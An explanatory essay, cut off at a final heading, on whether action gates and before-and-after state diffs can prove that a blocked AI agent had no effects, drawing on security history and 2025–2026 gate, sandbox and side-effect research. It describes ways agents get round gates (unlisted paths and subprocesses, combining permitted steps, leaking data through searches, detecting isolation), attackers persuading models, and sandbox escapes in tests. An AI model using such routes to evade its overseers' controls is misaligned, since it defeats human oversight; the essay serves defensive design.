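# Can an action gate certify that a blocked AI agent caused no effects?

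## What is an action gate, and what is it said to prove?

An action gate is software that sits between an AI agent and its tools and decides whether each action the agent requests will run. An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools such as a shell, a file system, an email service or a web browser. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent searches the mailbox, retrieves the messages and writes to local storage in successive calls.

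An action gate lets developers stop an agent's call before it does anything. Developers want this because access that lets an agent save a summary often lets it overwrite or delete other files too. Some also want to show afterwards that an agent they stopped did nothing, so they pair the gate with a state diff, which compares the system's recorded state before and after a run. They reason that if the gate refused every risky action and the diff is empty, the agent had no effects. How far that reasoning holds depends largely on what counts as an effect.

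### One tool call, step by step

A developer who builds an agent gives the model a list of tools, with each tool's name and a description of its inputs. To call a tool, the model outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and a set of arguments. Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's application extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model, which then continues. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the same process.

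The gate goes in the gap between the request and the run. Until something runs, the request is only a proposal, and the proposal includes the arguments and any explanation the model gives for it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, works through a case with the shell command `rm -rf`, which deletes a whole directory without asking for confirmation:

1. The model outputs a request for the shell tool, with the deletion command as its argument.
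2. Claude Code compares the request with a filter that the developer has set for deletion commands. The request matches, so Claude Code starts a short script before running anything.
3. The script extracts the command, finds `rm -rf` in it and returns the decision "deny".
4. Claude Code reads the decision, blocks the call and shows the model the reason.

If the command had deleted a single file, the script would have ended without a decision, and Claude Code would have applied its ordinary permission checks to the call. The script can block a call, but ending without a decision does not approve it. It is also very short, and Anthropic's version checks one field of the request for one string of characters.

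Other gates return more than a refusal. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) specifies how agents access tools. Under it, a server that declines to execute a request returns a draft of the action and a fixed reason code that the agent's software can recognise, such as `agent.auto_execute_disabled`. The server saves the draft and writes an entry in its audit log before it answers, so a refusal adds to the server's storage even though the action never runs.

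*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) traces an action from a user's request to an internal goal, a plan, one or more tool calls, and finally a concrete operation with all its parameters filled in. The final operation may differ materially from the request. A gate that checks tool calls acts late in this chain, which is mostly an advantage because it evaluates a particular command rather than a stated intention. But a tool call is still not the operation itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore separates checks on proposed calls from execution confinement, which restricts the processes and resource accesses through which a tool does its work. Confinement can cover paths that a check on the call may miss.

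Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, including web search. A search has usually finished before the developer's application receives any record of it, so a gate inside the application is too late to block it.

### How a gate differs from a filter or a sandbox

People who sell or build safeguards for agents use several overlapping terms. *Agent guardrails, action gates, harnesses, and governance* (Tiwari, 2026) sorts them by what each acts on. Guardrails filter the model's input and output text. The action gate checks each tool call against the agent's identity, permissions and current task. The harness is the environment in which the agent runs, including the sandbox that isolates it from other sessions. Governance is the process by which people decide what agents may do. Tiwari argues for treating the gate separately because text can pass every content filter and still trigger a harmful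 call.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a gate that intercepts each tool call, evaluates it against a written policy and produces a cryptographically signed record of the decision. Uchibeke contrasts this with a sandbox, which limits how far damage can spread but can still let an unauthorised action run inside it. The gate's check took a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 measurements. Uchibeke also tested the gate against live attackers, with a $5,000 bounty, and logged 4,437 decisions across 1,151 sessions. Attackers persuaded the model to do what they wanted 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while a comparable group made 879 attempts under a restrictive policy and none succeeded.

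The drop to zero is impressive, but the gate achieves it by blocking actions, not by making the model harder to persuade. A model that an attacker has fooled can keep producing bad proposals while the count of successful attacks stays at zero.

### A demonstration from January 2026

In January 2026 Fr0_Tech, a new user of the technology forum Hacker News, posted a small demonstration of this idea as a "Show HN", the forum's label for users' own projects. Fr0_Tech had grown uneasy about autonomous systems that touch files, shells and networks but depend for their safety on a well-written prompt or on logs read later. In the demonstration, the agent could propose any action, but those with side effects needed explicit authorisation before they could run.

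In the demonstration, the agent proposes a plan that includes deleting files, changing configuration, restarting services and making network calls. Only an analysis step with no side effects runs. The output is a trace of the proposals and refusals and, in Fr0_Tech's words, "a diff proving that nothing changed". Fr0_Tech reported spending most of the time trying to get past the boundary by impersonating someone, pleading urgency, asking for just one exception and pretending that it was all a simulation. The agent kept proposing actions, but execution stayed blocked.

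Fr0_Tech describes the work as "a proof-of-concept" and asks for technical feedback on whether the result is a meaningful proof that the controls were enforced. The post received very little feedback. One reader asked for the backstory, and another objected to the new account, the plain zip file and the unclear instructions, but nobody in the thread discussed what the diff proved.

It still deserves an answer, because the demonstration is small enough to examine in full and its four blocked proposals would affect quite different parts of a system. Deleting files and changing configuration would alter stored data. Restarting a service would interrupt a running program but might leave every file unchanged. A network call would send something to another machine, where no comparison of the local disk could detect it.

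*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for coding agents in which a piece of work may move to a status such as "tested" or "ready to merge" only when fresh, machine-checkable evidence satisfies a gate. It defines "proof" as evidence the gate will accept under a stated trust model. Fr0_Tech's diff can be a proof in that sense for anyone who trusts the program that recorded the state and agrees that it recorded the right things.

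### Reference monitors and the trusted computing base

The idea of a checkpoint that every action must pass is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the findings of a panel that the US Air Force had convened because it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed that one of the users might be malicious and able to write and run any program. Its answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The panel set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking:

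- It must be tamperproof, since an attacker who can alter the mechanism can make it approve anything.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same conditions themselves.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the other two conditions hold.

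These conditions are hard to meet, as the panel showed by applying them to a Honeywell computer of the day. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the conditions either, because it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

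The three conditions still appear almost word for word in the US government's current catalogue of security controls, as CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows, but none of its baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems requires them. Anderson explicitly assumed that the system knows who its users are, that somebody has physically secured the machine and protected its communications, and that the hardware works.

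The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. The smaller it is, the fewer places a fault could make the claim false. For agents, the most pressing question is whether it includes the model. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour is probabilistic, so a monitor built from one might refuse correctly 99% of the time and leave an attacker the other 1% to exploit. A gate made of ordinary deterministic code takes the model out of the trusted computing base, at least for the claim that refused actions do not run. The base still includes the gate's own code, the software that routes calls through the gate, the operating system and the hardware. Relying on a state diff as well adds the program that records and compares the state.

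*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states this as a theorem about a "Command Gate". The gate uses a tuple (A, T, P, σ), where A is a finite set of action types, T is a system of types for their parameters, P is a set of policy conditions and σ is a function that authorises or denies each action. If σ is deterministic, contains no language model and evaluates every action before it runs, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action outside A or one that σ denies. This follows almost immediately from the assumptions, and the hard part is building a gate that satisfies them. The paper limits the guarantee to authorisation and does not extend it to the model's behaviour, so the model may still suggest unsafe actions in text.

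### Four meanings of "no effects"

Suppose, then, that a gate has refused all four of the proposals in Fr0_Tech's demonstration. Somebody who goes on to say that the agent had no effects could mean any of these, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The refused action did not run.
2. The recorded state did not change.
3. No observer of the system could learn anything from the agent.
4. Nothing in the world differs because the agent ran.

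The Command Gate theorem concerns Claim 1, which Uchibeke's attackers failed to break. In the demonstration, this claim means that the deletion, the configuration change, the restart and the network call never happened. Whether real gates satisfy even this claim depends on how well they meet Anderson's conditions.

An empty diff supports claim 2, but only for the state that was recorded. Claim 2 is broader than claim 1 because it also covers changes that didn't come from the refused actions, but neither claim implies the other. A network call could get past the gate and leave every recorded file unchanged, which would make claim 2 true and claim 1 false. The reverse can happen under *OpenPort Protocol*, where the action does not run but the server stores a new draft and a new log entry, so a diff that included them would not be empty.

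Claim 3 is about information, whereas the earlier claims are about actions. It says that an observer, meaning any person or program with a view of the system, would have seen the same thing whatever the agent did. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. Fr0_Tech's demonstration lacks it if the observer is the person reading the trace, because the trace shows what the agent proposed. Most operators would not want noninterference here, since a log of refusals is useful only because someone can learn from the blocked proposals. Tiwari calls denied tool calls the most operationally significant signal an agent system produces, because a sudden rise in them can point to a faulty policy, a misbehaving agent or an attack.

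Claim 4 has no boundary. It covers whatever people do after reading the trace, on any machine and at any later time. "Nothing changed" accurately describes an empty diff, which is claim 2, but a reader who sees the phrase without the diff will probably take it to mean claim 4. Suppose an administrator reads the four blocked proposals, decides that restarting the service was a sensible idea, and restarts it by hand an hour later. The gate worked and the diff at the end of the run was empty, but the service still went down briefly because the agent had proposed restarting it.

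## Does a refusal guarantee that the action was not carried out?

A refusal guarantees that the action did not run if two conditions hold. First, every route by which the agent could cause the effect must pass through the gate. Security engineers call this complete mediation, and it is the "always invoked" condition that Anderson's panel set for a reference monitor. Second, the gate must fail closed, meaning that it refuses when it crashes, times out or cannot find its policy.

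Under these conditions, a refused action does not run, because an action runs only if the gate permits it. This is the argument behind the Command Gate theorem, and it holds whether the model misread the task, followed an attacker's instructions or set out to cause damage.

Salas (2026) points out in *Authority at Commit Time* that a single central gate has the further advantage that an agent that loses its connection to the gate has to stop and wait, so an outage causes delay but lets nothing through.

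Since the argument is valid, any doubt has to be about the conditions. Several designs published in 2026 state them precisely enough to examine.

### What the designs assume

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a gate that gives one of three answers to each proposal: permit, defer (for example, until a person approves) or deny. The rule for running an action is:

Exec(A) ⇔ B(A, P, S) = PERMIT

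Here A is the action, P is the set of policies, S is the state of the system and B is the decision function. B always returns the same decision for the same inputs, and a failure to decide counts as a denial or a deferral. When the gate permits an action, it issues a signed token tied to that action, and the software that operates the tool rejects any request without a valid token.

On a single workstation, Fatmi made 10,000 attempts each to call a tool directly, to reach it through different client software, and to reuse an old token for a new action. All of them failed. The gate also denied or deferred the action in all 200 tests of timeouts and emergency stops.

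Fatmi reports a coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, which fits less well with these results. The paper defines coverage as 1 minus the share of execution attempts in which an action ran without a valid token, so the figure literally means 7 unauthorised executions in every 10,000 attempts. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test software deliberately injected. These may never have reached a tool, but the published formula does not separate failed attempts from successful ones.

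Failing closed also protects only against failures that the gate can detect. Salas tested local gateways, which decide for themselves when no central gate is available, and gave one of them a clock that was wrong by more than its declared margin. The gateway did not detect the error, so it allowed an action about 26 milliseconds too early instead of refusing it.

A gate also has to recognise the same action under different wording to refuse it consistently. An agent might ask to "deploy" a payments service to "prod" in one request and to "release" it to "production" in another. Fatmi's gate converts both requests to a single form with fixed verbs, default values and field order, and decides on that form alone. It discards any explanation the model gives, so a persuasive argument cannot change the decision.

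This approach is sensible when a developer can list the possible operations in advance, as with refunds or deployments. It is much harder to apply to a shell, which accepts whole programs, because two programs that look nothing alike can have the same effect. For example, the short script in Anthropic's documentation searches a command for `rm -rf`, so it misses other spellings of that command and other ways to delete a directory.

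Fatmi's remaining stated assumptions are that the gate sits on every execution path, the single form captures everything relevant, and the tools obey the gate's decisions. Side effects that a tool produces implicitly are out of scope. A system with a path around the gate does not conform to the design, so a bypass would be a fault in how the system was built and would not disprove the formal guarantee. An operator still has to know whether a particular system conforms before relying on the guarantee.

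He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, rely on credentials instead. Their agent holds none for the infrastructure it manages. It sends proposals to a component called the airlock, which signs a certificate for each one it admits, and a separate broker verifies the certificate just before making the change. Their argument that a refused proposal cannot change the infrastructure has four steps:

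1. The infrastructure accepts changes only from the broker.
2. The broker acts only on a certificate that carries the airlock's valid signature.
3. Only the airlock can produce that signature, as long as its private key stays secret.
4. The airlock signs only proposals that have passed every check the policy requires.

A reviewer can read and test the software described in steps 2 and 4, and step 3 depends on ordinary key management. Step 1 depends on the infrastructure and is true only while no other credential can make the same change. A forgotten administrator key would make step 1 false even if the code for the airlock and the broker stayed the same.

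The prototype could not test step 1 because it used simulated adapters instead of real cloud services. He and Yu reported an unsafe admission rate of 0.4% over 2,500 attempts, but this rate measures how often the gate permitted actions it should have refused, not how often refused actions ran anyway.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, turn complete mediation into a property that developers can test for each action. Their system, SpecHarness, checks an agent's work against the written instructions for its task. They call an action *a* closed under this condition:

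Closed(a) ⇔ for every available path π, if π can produce an effect equivalent to a, then the system either governs π or denies it

A path is governed if it goes through the same authorisation as the action itself. This definition suits the claim that a refused action did not run, because it covers anything with the same effect, whereas a list of forbidden tool calls covers only those calls. Li and colleagues' promise that an agent cannot bypass a refusal applies only to closed actions.

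They then ran 1,628 test cases on the actions they hoped to treat as closed and found 11 violations. All 11 came from the 748 cases that tried another route to the action, such as an alternative path, a fallback, or a subprocess (a program started by another program). Subprocesses did worst, with 4 violations in 132 cases. The other 880 cases, which tested direct access, malformed proposals, and tokens that were out of date or had the wrong scope, produced no violations.

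Li and colleagues excluded the affected paths from their guarantee. Of the 250 mandatory requirements they extracted from one benchmark's tasks, 110 were tied to closed actions. For the other 140, SpecHarness lets the action run in isolation and checks the result afterwards. It can then reject the work, but a rejection at that stage does not mean that the action never ran. Even for closed actions, the guarantee does not cover undeclared external channels or effects that the system cannot observe.

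### Paths that nobody listed

An audit of this kind covers the paths its authors thought of. Salas tested what a gate records when an audit misses a path. In the control run on one machine, a central service authorised 18 actions and an independent external service recorded 18 effects. In another run, Salas added eight effects that bypassed the central service by using direct credentials. The external service recorded 26 effects, while the central service's ledger still held 18 and was internally consistent.

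Comparing the ledger with the external service's own journal exposed all eight within 61 to 130 milliseconds, but only after the effects had happened. The comparison worked because the journal was designed to be complete, which an operator cannot assume of a real outside service. A gate's record of a refusal can therefore be accurate even when the same action is carried out somewhere else.

Salas says that the protocol specifies complete mediation but does not enforce it. Enforcement requires keeping credentials away from the agent, controlling outgoing network traffic, routing every tool through an adapter that the central service controls, and auditing for effects that bypassed the service. These measures all depend on configuration, which can change after an audit.

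A path around the gate matters only if the agent uses it, and Anthropic has tested its models for similar behavior. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, also reported the improvement.

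Controlled tests of a sandbox suggest that models differ in how likely they are to leave an intended boundary, so a developer who has tested a gate with one model cannot assume the result holds for another. These tests do not estimate how often an agent would get around a particular gate in ordinary use.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss in testing. If an agent would bypass the gate in 3% of scenarios, a developer who ran 20 independent scenarios would have a 54% chance of never seeing it happen. "No other path" is therefore an empirical assumption about a particular system, and a short run of clean tests is weak evidence for it.

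### Read-only actions that have effects

Developers usually let an agent read more freely than it can write. In Fr0_Tech's demonstration, the only step that ran was an analysis with no side effects. A read-only diagnostic query is at the bottom of He and Yu's scale of autonomy, below restarting a service.

Reading data often changes something. A database may log the query, a cloud provider may charge for it, and a search engine's operator receives the words the agent searched for. Most operators would reasonably ignore one more log entry or a fraction of a cent. Sending data to another organisation is more serious because nobody can take it back. Salas therefore counts this as an effect, even when the tool call is "nominally read-only", and argues that the gate should cover it.

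Suppose a gate refuses to let an agent email a customer's address to an outside company, but allows web searches. If the agent then includes the address in a search, the search company receives it. The gate did block the email, as recorded in its log, but the agent still disclosed the address outside the organization.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what "the action" means. If it means the particular call that the gate refused, the gate stopped it. But the operator who wrote the rule probably wanted to prevent the disclosure, and the refusal did not prevent it. Under Li and colleagues' definition, disclosing the address was not a closed action, because an ungoverned path led to an equivalent effect.

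The gate's developer often cannot tell from inspecting the tool whether a query has effects, because that depends on software that somebody else runs. Fatmi leaves tool implementations outside the trusted computing base, so the proof about refused actions does not cover what a permitted read may do. A developer can treat any call that leaves the machine as a write. This addresses much of the problem, but the agent then needs permission to look anything up online.

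### Allowed actions that add up to the refused one

An agent can also reach a refused result through several permitted steps. He and Yu describe an agent that, while trying to fix a failing service, opens a firewall, widens an access role, rolls back a service and exports some logs. Each step is plausible during an outage, and a gate that checks them one at a time might approve them all. Together they could expose private systems and data, which the same gate would have refused as a single request.

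The simplest cases involve quantities. A gate that refuses payments above $1,000 but considers each payment alone will allow two payments of $600. Fatmi's policies can depend on the system's state as well as the action, and can include a ceiling on total spending, which would block the second payment.

A ceiling works because someone decided in advance what to add up. The firewall case has no obvious total because the danger comes from combining an open port with a wider role, and a policy can refuse that combination only if its author foresaw it. Before each change, He and Yu's broker checks whether the system still matches the state on which the airlock based its approval. This detects outdated approvals, but it does not by itself identify a step that completes a harmful sequence, since every step may rest on current information.

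This does not contradict the narrow guarantee, because the gate never received the combined request in this run and so never refused it. But an operator who knows that the gate refuses a certain kind of action may wrongly conclude that the agent cannot bring about the same result.

### Combining several gates

An organisation may want separate gates for different concerns, such as whether the agent has permission, whether the budget allows the action and whether the data behind it is valid. In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, Besanson (2026) works out when combined gates keep their individual guarantees.

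If the gates only judge the action and the strictest answer wins, any one gate's refusal is final. The order of the gates also makes no difference, and adding a gate never lets more actions through. Besanson confirmed these two properties with a program that checked every combination of up to four answers.

A refusal may not be final if the organisation adds up scores from the gates and runs the action when the total reaches a threshold. Besanson claimed that every scoring rule of a very broad kind would let some refused actions through, but retracted the claim when an independent reviewer found a counterexample. Suppose three gates each give a score from 0 to 1, a refusal scores 0, and the threshold is 2.5. One refusal limits the total to 2, so the action cannot run.

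Under the corrected result, a weighted sum can let a refused action through exactly when the threshold is at most W − w, where W is the sum of the weights and w is the smallest weight. In the reviewer's example, W − w is 2, so each gate keeps its veto at a threshold of 2.5 but not at 2.

Gates that can change an action cause a harder problem. In one of Besanson's simulated purchases, the permission gate allowed an order that appeared to be worth 31.06, because the agent's limit was 35.54. Meanwhile, the data gate corrected a wrong unit cost, which raised the order's value to 40.02, and the order went ahead above the limit. The permission gate had checked the uncorrected order, so it did not refuse the one that ran. In a scenario built to provoke this, a run of 10,164 decisions produced 239 such cases.

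Besanson's remedy is to make the corrections first and then put the final version through every gate again. Across 30 runs with this procedure, no action that ran violated any gate's rules. The proof rests on seven assumptions:

- Each gate gives the same answer for the same inputs.
- The process of correction stops after a limited number of steps.
- Correcting the data a second time changes nothing further.
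- The replacement data itself passes the data gate's checks.
- The system recalculates every value that depends on a correction.
- Every relevant gate checks the final version.
- Nothing relevant changes between the final check and the execution.

The sequence of corrections also matters. Besanson compared two corrections, one that replaces bad data and one that shrinks an order to fit the budget, and the result depended on which came first in 86 of 243 test cases. An organisation that uses both therefore has to choose a sequence and treat it as part of its policy.

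Besanson withdrew or narrowed other claims after review. An earlier draft stated that checking every gate once is safe if and only if the corrections never affect the other gates' answers. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a gate's answer might change only for actions that another gate blocks anyway. Besanson also narrowed the general safety theorem to the cases that the review had certified and dropped a claim that one log entry is enough to reconstruct the original data.

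When several agents share a system, the hardest assumption to satisfy is probably that nothing changes between the final check and the execution. One agent can spend the remaining budget or alter a setting just after another agent's action has passed the check. To shorten this interval, He and Yu's broker makes its checks immediately before it calls the infrastructure. Some interval remains because the call takes time to arrive and take effect.

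## What does an unchanged system state show?

An empty state diff shows that the items the developer chose to record had the same values at two moments. If an agent proposed deleting a directory and every file in it is still there afterwards, unchanged, the deletion almost certainly did not happen. To conclude more than that, a reader has to know what the developer recorded, when, and what else was running on the machine.

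### Making a state diff

System administrators were comparing snapshots long before anyone built agents. Kim and Spafford (1993), in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, describe a tool for Unix computers that they wrote after a series of break-ins on the Internet, when administrators were struggling to find all the back doors that intruders had left behind. It works like this:

1. The administrator lists the files and directories to monitor and the attributes that matter for each, such as owner, permissions, size and contents.
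2. On a clean machine with no network connection, Tripwire records those attributes. For the contents it stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file, which avoids keeping a second copy.
3. The administrator moves the record to read-only storage, so that an intruder cannot edit it to match the altered files.
4. The machine goes back into use.
5. Tripwire later scans the same files, compares the results with the record and lists every file that has appeared, disappeared or changed.

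The hash has to be long enough that two different files almost never share one. Kim and Spafford tested several kinds of hash on 254,686 files and found thousands of accidental matches with 16-bit hashes but none with 128-bit ones. The first step is harder to get right than hashing, which is rarely the weak point today.

Most files on a working computer are supposed to change, and a complete report would make the few changes that matter hard to find. Tripwire therefore lets the administrator ignore some changes. Its template for log files disregards their size, timestamps and contents, and a sample configuration records the existence of a temporary directory but nothing inside it. Kim and Spafford remark that, even with such exclusions, "Files seem to change for many unforeseen reasons." The exclusions are sensible, but Tripwire will report nothing if a program writes only to excluded places.

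An empty diff means that the parts of the system's state that the developer records are the same at the end of a run as they were before it. Unrecorded parts may have changed, and recorded parts may have changed and then changed back before the run ended.

### Empty diffs and influential agents

Suppose again that the gate refuses all four proposals in Fr0_Tech's demonstration, including the restart and the configuration change. The diff may still be empty or not, and the agent may or may not have influenced something outside itself. All four combinations can occur:

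| | The agent influenced nothing | The agent influenced something |
|---|---|---|
| **Diff empty** | Nobody reads the trace, and nothing else on the machine changes. | An administrator reads the blocked restart after the second snapshot and restarts the service by hand. |
| **Diff not empty** | A scheduled update replaces a configuration file during the run, as it would have done anyway. | An administrator watching the run agrees with the blocked configuration change and makes it before the second snapshot. |

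The gate worked correctly in every cell. The diff cannot show that the agent had no effects, because that depends on the column and the diff distinguishes only the rows.

### Changes that a diff misses

A restarted service may be down for ten seconds and running normally again by the second snapshot. Files can also be created and deleted between snapshots. *Alcatraz*, by Liang, Sun and colleagues, tests a tool that runs a program on redirected files and then copies back only the net changes. One benchmark created and deleted 1,515 files, which left nothing to copy back, so the tool finished that stage in 0.07 seconds. A version that repeated every operation took 225 seconds. The net changes contained no trace of those files. More frequent snapshots would catch some such files, and a log of individual operations would catch the rest.

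Some changes never appear in the recorded set. AppWorld is a test environment for agents that simulates nine everyday applications, according to *ProST* (2025). When an agent logs out of one, the software adds its login token to a blacklist held in memory. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, point out that the database changes therefore do not fully capture which logins still work.

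Liu and Lu also rebuilt one finished AppWorld run in two ways. The database rows matched, but the random-number generators were at different points in their sequences. They then requested a password-reset code in each copy. Both copies returned the same response but stored different data. The difference disappeared when they set the generators to the same point before the request. Two systems with an empty diff between them can therefore behave differently at the next step.

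A developer can also record the memory of running processes. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox that captures it along with the files, within milliseconds. The snapshot would include a blacklist or the state of a random-number generator if the application ran inside the sandbox. But memory changes constantly, so a diff of all of it would hardly ever be empty, and the developer would soon have to choose what to exclude again.

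Output to a person is easy to overlook because it changes no file. Liang and colleagues ran a small program that sorts music files and prints a playlist on the screen. Their tool correctly reported that the file system had not changed, although the program had done what its user wanted. The trace of a blocked agent's proposals is also output to a person.

A snapshot of the local disk does not include state on other machines, which is harder still to record. An operator with access to the remote system can take snapshots there too, but these may be out of date. Zheng, Long and Yao (2026) note in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that copies of a database can lag behind the original, and that a request can time out after the remote system has already written the data. An operator who reads a lagging copy could record "no change" for a write that went through.

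Other programs and people also change the state while an agent runs. Tripwire's users traced some changes to intruders, others to colleagues who had updated a system without telling anyone, and at least one to a failing disk. Other programs can also undo an agent's change. If the agent deletes a file and backup software restores it before the second snapshot, the diff is empty.

### The state to compare with

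An empty before-and-after diff shows that the recorded state is the same at the end as at the start, rec(s_T) = rec(s₀). Showing that the agent had no effect on the recorded state requires a different comparison, rec(s_T) = rec(s′_T), where s′_T is the state the system would have been in at the same moment if the agent had not run. The empty diff establishes this exactly when nothing in the recorded set would have changed without the agent, so that rec(s′_T) = rec(s₀). That is a fair assumption for a sealed sandbox with nothing else in it, but usually a false one for a busy server.

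Suppose a cleanup job deletes old temporary files whenever a machine is idle, and an agent's analysis keeps the machine busy all night. In the morning the files are still there. The diff is empty because the agent prevented their deletion.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked on this problem for agents that learn from numerical rewards. They wanted to discourage needless disruption without listing every kind in advance. At each step, their agent receives its task reward minus a penalty, β · d(s; s′), where d measures how far the current state s is from a baseline state s′, and β sets the penalty's weight. The choice of baseline mattered a great deal.

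The agent learned to interfere when the starting state was the baseline. In one test world, a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. But an eaten dish counts as a departure from the starting state, so the agent took the dish off the belt. A before-and-after diff has the same fault, since it shows no effect when the agent prevents a change that would otherwise have happened.

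Krakovna and colleagues also tried an inaction baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. This is close to what people mean by causation, and it removes the agent's reason to interfere with the sushi. But it led to bad behavior in another environment, where the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The final state matched the baseline even though the agent had moved the vase twice, so a comparison made only at the end can miss what an agent did, even with the right baseline.

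Krakovna and colleagues prefer the stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. It suits a question about one refused proposal, while the inaction baseline suits a question about the whole run. Comparing states immediately after the action can miss delayed effects. Just after an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact, as it would be if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both states forward, with the agent inactive in each, and compare what follows. The administrator's restart after the second snapshot is also a delayed effect, and a diff taken when the run ends is too early to include it.

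The other choice is how to measure the distance between two states. A simple measure asks whether the system can still return to the baseline, but it gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over every state x in S

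S is the set of all possible states, and R(s; x) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from s to x. The formula averages how much harder each state has become to reach, compared with the baseline, and ignores any that have become easier. A real computer has far too many states for anyone to compute this, and the experiments used small grids. The formula still shows why the length of a diff is a poor guide to harm. Deleting the only copy of an encryption key changes one file and can make thousands of others permanently unreadable.

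Nobody can observe what would have happened in a past run without the agent. The nearest substitute is a second run without it, and researchers also compare pairs of runs to test for noninterference. But two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the agent. Liu and Lu replayed the recorded code of 71 failed AppWorld runs in isolated containers, with the original settings as far as they could reconstruct them. The printed output, the database changes and the benchmark's verdict all matched the original in only 42 cases. When they reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches were in the printed text. Without it, 66 runs matched in the first test and 70 matched with the resets. The database was therefore fairly repeatable, but in a simulation with no network, no other users and a fixed list of commands.

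### Running the agent on a copy

Developers can avoid much of the confusion about who changed what by giving a program its own copy to write to. Liang and colleagues call this one-way isolation. Their tool, Alcatraz, lets a program read the real system's files but redirects any changes to a private copy. The program reads back its own changes, while everything outside continues as before. At the end, the user inspects the differences and either commits them to the real system or discards them.

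To test this, Liang and colleagues modified a photo album program to include an attack that would let an outsider log in to the computer later. The altered login file was easy to spot in the list of changes, and they discarded the run. Committing changes can be harder. When they upgraded a web server inside the isolated environment, the original server kept writing to its own log files, so the two versions of the logs conflicted. They dropped the isolated version's logs and committed everything else.

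The version of Alcatraz built into the operating system slowed a web server by about 2%, two common utilities by 3–12% and a demanding file benchmark by 18%. A version that users could install without special privileges caused slowdowns of roughly 30–80%.

After a discarded run, the real files are as they would have been if the program had never written to them, which comes close to the inaction baseline. But Liang and colleagues leave covert channels aside and warn against using the tool to "certify" a program, because a malicious program could detect the isolation and behave well until it runs outside it.

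Several groups have since adapted the idea for AI agents. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) began by analysing 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose scope they could determine, 42% involved harm outside the agent's project. A diff from ordinary version control, such as Git, would miss that harm because version control tracks only selected files within a project. It also skips files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones.

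Their system, YoloFS, handles every file access by the agent's commands. It holds all changes in a staging area until the user commits them, and takes a snapshot after each command. If one command creates a file and a later one deletes it, the file still appears in the record of the first command. Zhong and colleagues also found that a diff of staged changes does not show blocked attempts to open files, so they log those attempts separately and display them next to the diff. A developer who pairs a gate with a state diff needs a similar log, because a refused access does not change the file.

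Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Anthropic's Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden, damaging side effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. In all 11, the damage stayed in the staging area. The agent noticed and reversed it in 8. In the other 3, the agent saw the changes and accepted them, in one case because it took the deletion of the source code for a normal part of deployment. So even a complete and accurate diff needs a reviewer who can tell which changes are wrong. On a realistic programming workload, YoloFS performed as well as the ordinary file system, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. YoloFS covers only files, not databases, web applications or cloud services.

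*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a simpler approach, a sandbox that copies the workspace before any command that might change it and restores the copy if the command fails. It restored the workspace after all 20 failures in the test. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but the average time reported for installing a software package rose from 4.69 seconds without the sandbox to 6.51 with it, an increase of about 39%. A more serious limitation is that the sandbox restores the copy only when a command ends with an error, so a command that succeeds in doing the wrong thing keeps its changes. The sandbox also makes no copy for commands on a list of safe ones. Yan acknowledges that restoring files cannot undo a web request or an email.

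A developer can also compare changes with what somebody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an approved database update that succeeds but also leaves behind a notification nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, collects the lasting changes within a controlled boundary and compares them with the approval before committing anything. In tests on 206 business tasks, it stopped every incorrect commit and allowed every clean run. This is stricter than checking the action alone, but it covers only changes inside the boundary.

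### What benchmarks learn from the final state

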